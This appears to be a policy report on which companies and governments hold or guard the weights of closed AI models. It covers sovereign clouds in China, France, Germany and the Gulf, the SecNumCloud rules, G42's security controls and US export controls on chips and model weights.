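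Microsoft and OpenAI keep OpenAI's models off servers in China because both companies fear theft, according to World Journal's *彭博：微軟無視美中AI角力 在中國大賣OpenAI模型*, a Chinese-language summary of the Bloomberg report. Customers connect over the internet to data centres in Singapore and other countries. 林, in *微軟靠OpenAI模型大賺中國財 字節、美團及騰訊都是客戶*, adds that this arrangement follows from Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI.

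Both summaries rely on Bloomberg's unnamed sources, so they count as one piece of evidence. Microsoft and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. The account is still plausible, because the companies had an obvious reason to keep the weights out and a working alternative.

The Bloomberg account is more specific about where the machines are than earlier coverage, which gave a different impression. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Azure China offers Chinese businesses a loophole to OpenAI’s departure* connected access to OpenAI's models in 2024 with the Azure service that 21Vianet operates. But a company in China can buy access to a model hosted outside China.

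Microsoft's list of differences between the Chinese region and global Azure has entries for speech, translation, chatbots and a machine learning platform, but none for an OpenAI service. The omission fits Bloomberg's account without proving it, because the list covers only services that differ. Microsoft's *Azure in China documentation* also advertises a service that uses AI to extract information from documents.

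The region probably holds some closed American weights, because its speech recognition and translation services depend on trained models and Microsoft gives the region's AI services a Chinese web address. These models are far less valuable than frontier models, which are among the most capable available. Customers can also use the machine-learning platform to run models whose weights are already public.

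No company has publicly confirmed that closed frontier weights from an American developer are on 21Vianet's machines, and the reporting suggests that OpenAI's are not. Microsoft does not offer Anthropic's models in China, according to Bloomberg. The evidence is less clear for other developers, because Microsoft sells a variety of models there and the report does not give a location for each.

Serving the models from Singapore protects the weights, but it does not stop customers from "distilling" the models, which means training a new model on the answers of an existing one. Distillation requires only ordinary customer access. A distilled model usually imitates some of the original's abilities, whereas stolen weights would provide the model itself. OpenAI has complained privately that Microsoft does too little to stop Chinese companies from distilling its models. Microsoft uses automated monitoring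 to detect customers who build competing products, but Bloomberg's sources said it does not watch Chinese customers more closely than others.

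## How do Europe's sovereign clouds divide access between vendor and operator?

The documents for Azure in China don't specify who approves a Microsoft engineer's access to the region or who monitors the session. France regulates such matters in a public standard, and its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, grants the SecNumCloud qualification to cloud services that meet it. S3NS, which runs Google's technology, is qualified. Bleu, which runs Microsoft's, was still working towards qualification in September 2026. Delos, which also uses Microsoft's technology, follows German requirements instead.

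### What SecNumCloud requires

ANSSI's standard, *Prestataires de services d’informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022), makes the operator responsible for all infrastructure administrators, the people who keep the machines and the cloud's own software running. Another company's staff may help provide the service, but the operator must control their accounts and access.

The operator must vet everyone involved in the service. It must look more closely at people who can raise their own permissions, act without leaving a trace or alter the logs, because they could copy a model and hide the evidence. Their employment contracts must refer to the legal protection of trade secrets and intellectual property. All staff sign a charter that forbids them to disclose what they learn at work without the customer's written permission.

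If a developer stored weights in a qualified cloud, the operator would have to be able to list everyone with access to that storage. It reviews access rights once a year and permission to use shared technical accounts every three months. Anyone who needs a shared account must first log in under their own name. The operator's administrative tools must be unreachable from public networks.

Support staff have no access to customers' data by default. If a repair requires the operator to change something, the work counts as administration and the stricter rules apply. On paper, this clarifies a point the Chinese documents leave vague, because a visiting engineer who changes the system is doing work the operator is responsible for.

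But ANSSI warns that the standard gives only contractual commitments, not a strong technical guarantee, that the operator itself won't reach customers' data. It advises customers who want technical protection to encrypt their data with tools they control. It also warns that virtual machines, which share hardware, are less well separated from each other than physical ones.

The rules on foreign companies are stricter. An operator must assess the risk that suppliers or subcontractors will breach confidentiality and list the remaining risks from non-European laws that allow data collection without the customer's consent. According to *Inside SecNumCloud 3.2*, a guide by the French cloud company Scalingo, a single non-European shareholder may hold at most 24 percent of the operator, and non-European shareholders together may hold at most 39 percent.

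Vincent Strubel, the head of ANSSI, said in January 2026 that a qualified operator may still use non-European suppliers, provided they have no access to customers' data. LeMagIT's *Cloud de confiance ou « d'obéissance » ?* reports his explanation and adds that the operator's employees must be European nationals. The standard's chapter on personnel requires vetting but has no nationality rule, so that condition may come from elsewhere in the scheme or from an imprecise summary.

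SecNumCloud qualification takes two to three years and involves 263 requirements and 1,200 checks, according to LeMagIT's *SecNumCloud, premier bilan 10 ans après la sortie du référentiel de sécurité*. In the process described in LeMagIT's *SecNumCloud*, ANSSI accepts the application at J0, approves the plan of the operator's chosen outside assessor at J1, and makes its decision at J3. The qualification lasts three years, and auditors examine a third of the service each year.

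French public bodies have a strong reason to want AI models hosted in clouds qualified under the SecNumCloud standard. ChannelNews' *Orange Business obtient une seconde qualification SecNumCloud pour Cloud Avenue* reports that a government order of 12 August 2026 approved the current version of the standard and set requirements for particularly sensitive state data. Such data has had to be in a qualified cloud since 22 August, according to Clubic's *Grande nouvelle pour Free Pro, qui décroche enfin le graal*, which put the number of qualified providers at nearly fifteen in December. A ministry could therefore use a closed AI model on that data only if the model's weights were in a qualified region.

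### S3NS

ANSSI qualified S3NS on 17 December 2025. ANSSI's *Décision de qualification d'un service* (2025) names the provider as Thales Cloud Sécurisé and covers rented machines, ready-made tools such as databases, and services for running packaged software. It also certifies that the service protects against non-European law.

Thales calls S3NS "entirely controlled" by Thales, which does not mean that Thales owns all of it. Google is thought to hold about 20 percent, according to *S3NS & Sovereignty* (Patience, 2026), an analysis for Futurum, a research firm whose clients include technology companies. A stake of that size would be within the 24 percent limit.

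S3NS employs nearly 200 people in France. *S3NS announces SecNumCloud qualification for PREMI3NS, its trusted cloud offering*, published by Thales, promises that only S3NS employees operate and manage PREMI3NS, the partner-operated region. Beckett's account makes clear that this does not rule out supervised help from Google. Both statements can be true if Google's engineers advise while S3NS's staff carry out the work, but neither source explains whether a Google engineer can ever log in.

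The best-documented part of the arrangement is how S3NS handles updates from Google, which Victor Vuillard, its technical and security director, describes in Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification*. S3NS intercepts each update and sends it to a quarantine environment that contains no customer data. Automated tools there open each finished program, check it against a set of security criteria and compare its behaviour with that of the previous version. S3NS then decides whether to install the update.

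About five million system components change in a year, or nearly 14,000 a day. A company of 200 people cannot read that much code, so the protection depends on what the automated tools can recognise. They should be good at catching a program that opens a new network connection. A skilled programmer would disguise a deliberate weakness as an ordinary mistake, which is much harder to detect. Thales does not say how many updates S3NS has refused.

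Vuillard's description also casts some doubt on Google's claim that the local partner builds all components from source code, because an operator that had built every program itself would have less need to take finished programs apart. Google makes the claim under the heading of security-critical systems, so S3NS may build only those from source and receive the rest ready-made. In that case, Google's own build systems would still produce much of what runs next to a customer's data, although S3NS's access to the source code helps it audit the software.

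Google is more closely involved when S3NS adds a new service. Patience describes a "turnup" phase in which Google delivers the service to S3NS's infrastructure. Customers can use it only after training, a security assessment and ANSSI's approval. S3NS expects to cut the time between delivery and customer access from about six months to about one. Customers would get new features sooner, but S3NS would have less time to learn each system before becoming responsible for it.

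Operators also need the vendor's help during outages. Beckett writes that operators have to send "upstream" some of the work that the vendor treats as routine. The operator therefore depends on the vendor most when something has broken, which is also when its own staff have the least time to supervise the vendor's staff.

The qualification covers particular services, and in March 2026 it did not yet include several that would help protect weights. Patience lists confidential virtual machines, a service for storing passwords and keys, and a tool that shows customers when administrators gain access, all awaiting qualification later in the first half of the year.

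The French qualification will not cover Thales' planned German region. SecurityBrief UK reports that Thales will seek separate local certifications there. Google Cloud lists its German region as a preview, a stage before general release.

### Bleu

Orange and Capgemini created Bleu as a company in January 2024 and each own half of it, according to Orange Business, Orange's arm for corporate customers. Microsoft therefore has no direct stake, but it supplies the technology. It describes the cloud as physically and logically isolated and managed by local staff.

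That description does not explain how Bleu examines Microsoft's updates, whether it can see the source code, or on what terms a Microsoft engineer may help with a fault. According to Strubel, Bleu or S3NS could keep its service in working order for six to twelve months if it lost access to the vendor's updates. Bleu can evidently run without daily help from Microsoft, but it needs regular code updates from Microsoft to stay secure.

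The qualification has taken longer than Bleu hoped. In early 2024, TM Forum's *Sovereign clouds roll in to Europe* reported that the company expected it in 2025. ActuIA's *Orange Business obtains SecNumCloud security visa for its Cloud Avenue SecNum offering* later gave a date in the first half of 2026. Bleu passed milestone J0 in April 2025 and J1 that November.

ChannelNews' *Bleu obtient les certifications ISO 27001 et HDS* reports that Bleu was still pursuing the SecNumCloud qualification when it announced two certificates it had received in August 2026, ISO 27001 for information security management and HDS for hosting health data. A French hospital could take both as evidence of sound management, but unlike SecNumCloud, neither tests whether Microsoft is shut out.

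Orange is one of Bleu's owners, but it is keeping its own most sensitive material out of Bleu for now. Converge Digest reports that Orange Business assessed more than 400 applications and is moving 70 percent of its IT infrastructure to Bleu, but will keep highly sensitive work on its own Cloud Avenue service. Bleu's missing qualification may be the whole reason, since a version of Cloud Avenue has been qualified since July 2025.

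### Delos and its second company

Delos adds two companies as custodians, one more than Bleu. Delos Cloud GmbH, the SAP subsidiary, is legally and organisationally responsible for the platform. Its partner Arvato Systems, an IT company in the Bertelsmann media group, operates the technology, according to Arvato Systems' *Delos Cloud and Bleu work more closely together* (2025). Microsoft's summary mentions only the SAP subsidiary as operator, so it omits the company whose staff probably have the most direct access to the machines.

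Two companies can check each other if one approves access and the other carries it out, but this arrangement also involves two sets of managers, suppliers and login systems. Delos and Arvato have not made public how they divide the administrator accounts, so a developer would need a contract specifying which company could access its weights and which would have to report a theft.

Arvato says the German cybersecurity agency, BSI, has tested and approved the technology. This assurance differs from the one S3NS offers, because approval of a platform does not establish who inspects the next update. A press release from BCC, carried in Mittelstand Cafe's *BCC ist Delos-Cloud-Partner für sichere Migration und Governance* (2026), describes German data centres and security-checked German personnel. BCC earns money by helping organisations move to Delos, so its claims need confirmation from Delos.

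In November 2025, Delos and Microsoft also announced an agreement that would give Delos the rights it needs to keep offering Microsoft's technology if a non-European government banned its use. Public bodies and regulated industries could then move from Microsoft's ordinary cloud to Delos. Felix Gerdes, who designs sovereign clouds at Arvato, doubts they could move in time, because a complete move would be long and difficult and Delos offers only some of Microsoft's services.

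If such a break came, any weights already in Delos would stay on machines that Delos and Arvato controlled. Microsoft could no longer send fixes, and an American developer might be unable to withdraw its model or even contact the people looking after it. In that situation, the agreement protects the German customer but makes the developer more dependent on the operator.

Bleu and Delos announced at the same time that their operations and technology teams would prepare for crises together. Gerdes suggests that the greatest benefit would come from exchanging information about attacks. That would not require access to each other's machines. If the cooperation extended to lending engineers, a French company's staff could become custodians of weights in Germany, but the companies had not worked out the details.

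### Where the vendor still runs the machines

In the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, Amazon's own companies and EU-resident staff do the work that S3NS does in France, so no outside company becomes a custodian. A developer that already trusts Amazon with its weights would have to assess a new team, but the vendor would be the same and the technology much the same.

In Germany, Google runs the platform and T-Systems holds the encryption keys for a service that has been available since April 2022, according to TM Forum. *Advancing sovereignty, choice, and security in the cloud for our customers* (Gallot, 2025) describes how Google's customers can keep encryption keys outside Google's systems, see the reason for each request to use a key, and refuse the request.

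Those keys protect the customer's data, and there is no sign that they would unlock the weights of a model that Google serves. T-Systems can therefore limit what Google does with a hospital's letters without becoming a custodian of Gemini. Strubel doubts that even the customer gains much, because he thinks a cloud provider must eventually have access to the key to process the data as well as store it.

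Microsoft announced a third approach, Data Guardian, in June 2025. When an engineer outside Europe needs remote access to the systems that hold European customers' data, Microsoft employees who live in Europe approve the access and monitor it in real time, and a tamper-evident log records the session. This should catch a dishonest engineer, but it offers little protection if Microsoft itself has to obey an order, because Microsoft employs both the engineer and the supervisor. Data Guardian applies to Microsoft's own European regions, so it doesn't show how Bleu or Delos handles visiting engineers.

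A foreign vendor may still operate a cloud service that a local company sells. S3NS sells a second product, CRYPT3NS, which adds encryption and data-location controls to Google's ordinary regions. Patience reports that it is available in France, Belgium and the Netherlands. If S3NS advertised a new AI model, a buyer would need to ask which product it belonged to, because in CRYPT3NS the weights could stay on machines that Google runs, and S3NS's staff would not be looking after them.

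### The dispute over American law

In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the American authorities without France's agreement. He said under oath that he could not, and added that Microsoft had never done so. His answer, which concerned data that Microsoft itself holds, confirmed the worry behind the CLOUD Act debate.

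Strubel argues that SecNumCloud's ownership rules are so far the only known way to cover this risk. LeMagIT takes this to exclude Amazon's and Microsoft's own European sovereign clouds, although Strubel does not name them. He accepts that the American vendors behind S3NS and Bleu remain subject to American law, but argues that Google cannot hand over data it has no access to. S3NS's managers told Patience that they would reject any request for data from the American government and that Google has no technical means of getting the data on its own.

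Sylvain Rutten, a consultant who used to run cloud infrastructure and security at the French company Docaposte, rejects this. He argues that American law takes effect wherever there is a jurisdiction, a means of control or a technological dependency. On this view, French data centres and French capital would make little difference if the software, support and updates stay under American influence, an arrangement he calls a "cloud of obedience".

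Rutten treats two dangers as one, though they call for different defences. The first is that Google receives an order to hand over data. Strubel's answer to that is convincing if Google has no access, and ANSSI's assessors have examined whether it does. The second is that Google changes the software or stops supplying it, and ownership rules can prevent neither. S3NS's quarantine offers some defence against a harmful update, and S3NS can run alone for six to twelve months if Google cuts it off.

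Strubel largely concedes the second point. He wrote that qualification "does not mean the absence of dependency" and that every cloud relies on chips and software that Europe does not fully control. He says this also applies to clouds built on open-source software, since nobody could maintain all of it alone. LeMagIT contrasts this with the view of Stéfane Fermigier, a French software entrepreneur, who thinks that talk of American dominance in open source overlooks Europe's strength in it.

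When the European Commission awarded cloud contracts in 2026, critics objected to S3NS's part in them because its technology comes from Google. Strubel had partly addressed this objection in January, when he said that preferring European suppliers may make sense as industrial policy but is not the purpose of SecNumCloud. S3NS is a reasonable choice for a buyer who mainly fears foreign court orders, but not for one who wants to stop relying on American software, however carefully S3NS inspects what it installs.

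The dispute matters less for model weights than for data if the developer is American. The American government does not need S3NS to get Gemini, because Google has its own copy of the weights in the United States. A European developer has more to gain. If the French company Mistral kept a closed model only on European-owned clouds, SecNumCloud's rules could prevent the American government from obtaining the weights through an order to an American cloud company.

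### Which closed models are inside the regions

When a company announces a model for a sovereign cloud, it may mean that it will put the weights on the region's machines, or only that users there can send requests to a copy elsewhere. ByteDance reportedly uses OpenAI's models in Singapore in the second way.

PREMI3NS has the hardware to hold a large model. Customers can rent Nvidia H100 chips in groups of eight, and each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory. Two groups together could hold a model with a trillion one-byte weights. But in March 2026, customers had to install and run their own models on these machines. S3NS planned to add Google's Vertex AI platform, which provides ready-made models, in the second half of the year. A blog run by Thales gave the start as the third quarter.

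Patience asked whether the new platform would include Gemini. The first catalogue would contain only open models, and Gemini would follow at an unspecified date. Google already offers Gemini on hardware it does not own, so the delay does not necessarily mean that it refuses to let the weights leave its own buildings. As of March 2026, Gemini was promised for S3NS but not yet running there. Google Cloud also lists Mistral among its sovereign partners, but the listing does not show which Mistral models are available in the region or whether they are closed.

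OpenAI has made the most specific announcement. In September 2025, it and SAP announced OpenAI for Germany, a public-sector service that would run on Delos with Azure technology and start in 2026. SAP planned to expand Delos to 4,000 AI chips. Delos would not need that many chips just to forward requests to OpenAI's models elsewhere, which suggests that the companies intended to put weights in the region. But SAP could also use the chips for other models, and the plan does not show that any weights have arrived.

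If OpenAI's models do arrive, they will be on machines that Arvato's staff operate for Delos, with software from Microsoft. OpenAI would then have three companies to assess for that one copy.

Microsoft's description of Bleu lists Azure's computing, storage, networking and identity services, and office programs such as Exchange and Teams. It does not mention OpenAI's models, but the list is too short to prove that Bleu lacks them. The fact that Bleu can sell Microsoft's office programs does not mean that it has the AI assistants Microsoft sells with them elsewhere.

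Amazon sells access to Claude through Bedrock in many of its ordinary regions, but it keeps a separate account for each developer in each region. Claude's availability in Frankfurt therefore doesn't show that the AWS European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg has a copy. To establish that, a buyer would have to find Claude in the sovereign region's own list of models and confirm that Amazon processes the requests there. If Anthropic did send the weights, it would be trusting a new set of Amazon's companies in addition to those it already trusts.

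The table separates plans from evidence that a service is running. "Unconfirmed" means that the sources discussed here do not settle the matter.

| Model and region | Announced | Running in the region |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini in PREMI3NS (S3NS) | Promised in March 2026, without a date | Not as of March 2026 |
| OpenAI's models in Delos | September 2025, for a start in 2026 | Unconfirmed |
| OpenAI's models in Bleu | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
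| Claude in the AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

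## Who will build, own and run the Gulf's AI data centres?

Unlike in the Chinese and French regions, two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, are due to run the computers at Stargate UAE, near Abu Dhabi. The local partner, G42, mainly builds the site.

Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*.

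People often confuse the UAE-US AI Campus with Stargate UAE. The campus is a plan for up to five gigawatts of data centres, and Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster, is its first phase, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). The rest of the campus is still only planned.

### Landlord and operators at Stargate UAE

Khazna Data Centers, a unit of G42, is developing the site, according to Khaleej Times' *Inside the UAE's $30 bn AI bet* (2026). One of its executives talks of handing capacity over to customers, which suggests that Khazna would supply the building, power and cooling while OpenAI and Oracle administered the machines inside. OpenAI's announcement does not specify who will do the jobs in between, such as guarding the server halls and replacing failed disks.

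Who builds, owns and runs the data centres affects how exposed the weights would be to G42. If OpenAI and Oracle keep the control plane and the keys, G42 will have much less access than S3NS does, although G42's staff could still be near the machines every day.

G42's ownership makes orders from the Emirati state a particular concern. The UAE's national security adviser controls the company and could instruct it directly, whereas a Chinese agency would have to approach 21Vianet from outside. His control of G42 is not evidence that he has sought anyone's weights.

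Microsoft has some influence over G42. It bought a stake in the group, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board in 2024, according to Semafor's *Microsoft expands in UAE with $15.2B in investment* (2025). A director can ask about security and press for changes, but does not supervise technicians.

### Is the first part running?

In May 2025 OpenAI expected the first 200 megawatts to go live in 2026. By February 2026 the walls were up and electrical work was under way, according to a statement from the contractor ALEC in Zawya's *ALEC says work is progressing on the first 200MW*.

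In May 2026, Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador to the United States, said that the first 200 megawatts would come online "very soon" (Khaleej Times, *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE*, 2026). He also said that the first batch of advanced chips had reached the country, though they had not necessarily been installed at Stargate.

A promotional article in June said the first phase would be completed in the third quarter. In August, Khazna's chief commercial officer, Greg Jasmin, said two 100-megawatt buildings were enclosed, with equipment on their roofs and installation under way inside. He told Khaleej Times that Khazna would hand over capacity before the end of the year.

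The third quarter has now passed. On 27 October, The National still expected the first 200 megawatts this year but said it was unclear how far the work had progressed. On 4 November, OpenAI's regional policy lead, Rod Solaimani, discussed the partnership in *UAE sets global model in harnessing AI for societal progress* (2026), a report by the state news agency WAM that does not mention an opening. The public record therefore suggests that the site is still under construction, with chips on the way, and has no working cluster yet.

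### After the strikes on Amazon

In March 2026, Iranian attacks damaged two of Amazon's data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Six months later, Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had kept in only one of its UAE zones, according to the business publication EnterpriseAM.

A developer that lost a copy of its weights this way could send another. The bigger worry would be that firefighters, soldiers and demolition crews may all pass through the damaged building before anyone has counted the disks, and the usual entry records may not exist.

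Stargate UAE could be a target too. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video threatening it, with a map of the supposed site. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the complex is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, warned in October that AI facilities across the region could be targets if the war resumed.

The planned network of smaller sites, which Reuters reported in September, is a response to this threat. Officials are considering underground buildings, air defences, blast-resistant concrete and backup power. Some facilities for the most sensitive data, such as the military's, could go inside mountains. Reuters relied on unnamed sources and could not establish how close the authorities were to a final plan.

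Two of those sources said the first phase should go ahead with some added protection. G42 neither confirmed nor denied the redesign, replying that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that its specifics were under "continuous review".

Splitting the campus into smaller sites would keep more of it running after an attack, but it would also create more copies of any model it hosts. The National points out that large training runs work best when the chips are close together. The smaller sites would therefore be better suited to answering users' requests, and each would hold its own copy of the finished weights.

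Emirati officials have also shown interest in "digital embassies", small data centres that one state keeps on another's territory but governs under its own laws. Estonia already stores copies of government databases in a Luxembourg data centre that local officials cannot enter without Estonian approval. EnterpriseAM reports that no Gulf state has such an arrangement yet. If a ministry moved an AI service abroad in an emergency, the weights of any closed model it used might have to move too, and the developer would then have to assess a third country.

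Estonia's arrangement offers a possible answer to the fear of orders from a host government. The United States could in principle seek similar protection for American machines in Abu Dhabi, but OpenAI's announcement of Stargate UAE doesn't mention any.

### Microsoft, Core42 and Humain

Microsoft has its own chips in the UAE, separate from Stargate. Under licences from the Biden administration, it built up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s, an older AI chip used as a unit of measurement. In September 2025, the Trump administration let it ship the equivalent of 60,400 more. Microsoft says these later licences are based on "updated and stringent technology safeguards", but it did not publish the safeguards in its announcement.

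Core42, G42's cloud company, also sells a sovereign cloud based on Microsoft's Azure, and the Abu Dhabi government is a customer. Whether Core42 would be a custodian of a developer's weights depends on how that cloud is run. If it works like Bleu, Core42's employees would administer the machines. If it works like CRYPT3NS, which adds controls to Google's ordinary regions, Microsoft would still run the machines and Core42 would manage only the added controls.

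Core42 also operates in America. It is expanding a New York site from 18 to 60 megawatts and signed a lease in Minneapolis in May 2026, according to EnterpriseAM. So a developer that wanted to avoid Gulf operators would have to check who runs its American data centres too.

In Saudi Arabia, one company may fill several of these roles. The kingdom's Public Investment Fund set up Humain in May 2025 to develop AI infrastructure and the country's own models. UA.News reports that Humain has an agreement with Nvidia for up to 500 megawatts of computing over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300 chips.

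A model that Humain trained and ran on its own machines would have no extra custodian. If Humain hosted an American developer's closed model, it would be an outside company with access to the building, the hardware and possibly the control plane, which is closer to 21Vianet's position than to Khazna's. The chip agreement shows what Humain plans to buy, but not which models it will host or on what terms.

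### Are closed weights already in the UAE?

Some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's model weights were probably already in the UAE by November 2025. That month, Microsoft said it was using its chips there to provide access to advanced models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft itself, which most naturally means that the models were running in the country.

Microsoft did not name the models in its statement, and they may have been smaller or older than the developers' best. "Access" could also describe an application that runs on local chips and sends its hardest requests abroad. Still, the statement is better evidence than anything public about Bleu or Delos, because the sources on those two either describe plans or don't mention closed models.

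It is weaker evidence about G42. Microsoft obtained the chips under its own licences and says it uses them itself. That statement does not establish whether G42 or Khazna owns the buildings, or whether their technicians can touch the servers.

OpenAI has been less specific about Stargate UAE. In its announcement, it promised to make ChatGPT available throughout the UAE and said the cluster could serve people within 2,000 miles. OpenAI could keep the first promise using data centres abroad, but it would have little reason to operate a one-gigawatt cluster without training or running models there, and either would put weights on the machines. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, expects the finished cluster to connect every Emirati government agency to the most advanced models.

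Demand from the Emirati state is growing. On 2 November 2026, the national oil company ADNOC announced a partnership with G42 and OpenAI to use OpenAI's models in planning oil production. UA.News also reports agreements with the investment fund Mubadala and the Abu Dhabi government. These customers may well want to keep their data in the country, which would give OpenAI a reason to run the models there. The reports do not give the models' location.

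### What the American rule allows

Exporters normally need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, to send advanced AI chips to the UAE. In July 2026, BIS exempted sales to certain buyers through a rule published in the Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates Under the Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

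The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on an approved list. Some of those listed can also use a broader exception, Strategic Trade Authorization, for military and other sensitive goods.

| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips without a licence | Strategic Trade Authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes, until 6 April 2027 | No |
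| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes |
| MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund | No, but BIS intends to review its applications favourably | No |
| Other companies | Only if BIS approves them | Only if BIS approves them |

Khazna is not on the list by name. The approval of each American company explicitly covers its subsidiaries, but G42's entry names only one unit, G42 Cloud Technology. Khazna may not need approval if it only houses chips that OpenAI or Oracle receives and uses, but it could need approval if its own staff used the chips.

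G42 and Core42 will automatically lose their approval on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. According to the rule's introduction, they must "become U.S. companies" by that date or apply to keep their status. The rule does not define the phrase, but June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, told EnterpriseAM that it could mean moving their headquarters, coming under an American parent or changing their shareholders. She expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the approval without restructuring the companies.

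If the approval lapsed, exporters would again need licences to send chips to G42. The rule does not require anyone to return or switch off the chips already there, so any weights on them could stay where they were.

If G42 became an American company, American courts and officials could reach it more easily, which might reassure an American developer about its model weights. But G42's staff and buildings in Abu Dhabi would remain under Emirati law, so the company would answer to two governments.

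The rule does not mention model weights, the vetting of data-centre staff or the logs an operator must keep. When other companies apply for approval, BIS will consider their "compliance capabilities and track record", which could include such matters. BIS also has an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities to stop smugglers from diverting American goods. That work would not cover a file copied over a network.

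Washington arguably has closer control over Saudi Arabia's chips than over the UAE's. The United States can revoke Humain's licence for a particular product or user, whereas the UAE has a standing status. A licence is also an obvious place for BIS to set security conditions. Humain has narrower access to chips than G42, but a developer might prefer that arrangement if the licence required good protection for model weights. The developer could check this only if the conditions were public or shared with it.

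An Abu Dhabi company bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency venture, and some Democrats in Congress have asked whether the purchase influenced the chip approvals the UAE received. The purchase does not prove that it did, but the dispute makes it harder to treat American approval as the result of a purely technical security review.

### The export control on weights

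The United States has a separate export control on closed model weights. As of July 2026, it remained law, but BIS was not enforcing it.

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which included an export control on AI model weights. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, the control covers models trained with at least 10²⁶ mathematical operations. A developer would need a licence to send their weights to any country.

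BIS would normally approve licences for 18 foreign destinations, including France and Germany, and refuse them for the rest. The UAE is not among the 18 listed in *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, an alert by the law firm Wiley. If BIS enforced the control, a developer would probably get a licence to put a frontier model on S3NS's machines in France but, unless it qualified for an exception, not on G42's in Abu Dhabi.

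The rule linked exports to security as well as geography. Some exceptions required security measures, and the rule set conditions for storing certain advanced models in destinations with a higher risk of diversion (Faegre Drinker, 2025). The July 2026 rule for the UAE has no equivalent provisions.

BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* also addressed weights that customers create abroad. It warned cloud companies about customers based outside the favoured countries who rent computers to train controlled models. The cloud company was to ask whether the customer intended to export the finished weights and, if so, either apply for a licence or tell the customer to apply.

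In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would replace the AI Diffusion Rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told his officials not to enforce it in the meantime, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. Despite that title, BIS had only announced that it planned to rescind the rule.

A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the instruction not to enforce the rule was itself a rule that BIS should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury takes this to mean that the weights control still applies in law. It adds that the government has five years to act on export violations, so a developer that sends weights to the Gulf today is relying partly on future officials also choosing not to enforce the rule.

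BIS still applies the AI Diffusion Rule's chip controls to the UAE but leaves its controls on model weights unused. The July rule relies on the older rule's worldwide licence requirement for chips to keep restricting Emirati buyers who are not on the approved list, as the law firm Covington points out.

The administration has also shown that it can restrict particular models quickly. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to export its Mythos and Fable models or give any foreigner access to them. Anthropic could not exclude only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Two weeks later, a second letter exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for one model, Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

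The government's earlier position was that using software over the internet is not an export. An Emirati ministry could therefore use a model hosted in Virginia without an export licence for the model, while sending the weights to Abu Dhabi raised a separate legal question. The first letter treated both as exports. One of Anthropic's customers has challenged the letter in court, arguing in part that it exceeds the government's powers.

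A similar letter could stop OpenAI from sending a new model to Stargate UAE. It would be less useful for a model already there. OpenAI could delete its own copies if it still controlled the machines, but the letter would not retrieve a copy that someone else had made.

### G42's Regulated Technology Environment

G42 responds to security concerns mainly with its Regulated Technology Environment, a set of rules and technical controls for American chips. G42 says it developed the environment under the guidance of the American and Emirati governments and calls it a "gold standard".

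G42 says it screens and authorises staff before giving them access, restricts entry to buildings and computer systems, monitors activity continuously and keeps logs, and separates regulated equipment from the rest. It says these controls follow the principles of NIST SP 800-53, the American government's catalogue of security measures. That is a looser commitment than passing an audit against the catalogue.

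These safeguards could also protect weights, but G42 describes them only in relation to chips. It does not say whether a log would record someone reading a model file, or whether the developer could see the entry.

G42 also plans a monitoring system that would show where the chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. It is designed to address export officials' main worry, which is chips ending up in China or being used for a Chinese customer. Tracking the chips' location would not reveal that someone had copied a model, because copying does not move the chips.

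Another planned feature would use cryptography to track how the chips are used, down to individual tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. This might reveal a customer running an unauthorised model on G42's chips, but a thief would more likely run a stolen model on chips that G42 does not track.

G42 promises channels for "structured engagement" with regulators but does not name an outside auditor in its announcement. The American government may inspect the environment under unpublished licences or agreements. Without a public report from an inspector, a developer assessing G42 must rely on the company's own claims.

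It is also unclear whether the environment is still compulsory. G42 says the environment is meant to meet the obligations in export licences, but G42 has not needed a licence for advanced chips since July 2026. The July rule does not mention the environment. An agreement between the two governments may still require it, and G42 has a commercial reason to keep it because the company wants its approval to continue after April.

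The Emirati government makes a broader claim. Otaiba told Fortune (2025) that the arrangement with the United States sets a new standard for securing "AI models, chips, data and access". If he is right about models, some document should contain rules for model weights, but G42's public description of its environment contains none.

### G42 and China

American critics worry that technology sent to G42 could reach China. Chips might be smuggled or rented to Chinese companies. A Chinese supplier with access to G42's network, or an employee working for Chinese intelligence, could steal model weights.

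The public evidence concerns G42's business relationships and does not show that the company has passed on a developer's weights. Park told EnterpriseAM that both the UAE and Saudi Arabia have drawn attention in Congress over their links to China. She says G42 has since given up its ties with the Chinese equipment maker Huawei. Ties to an equipment supplier matter more here than shareholdings, because a supplier may have access to a company's servers and a shareholder normally doesn't.

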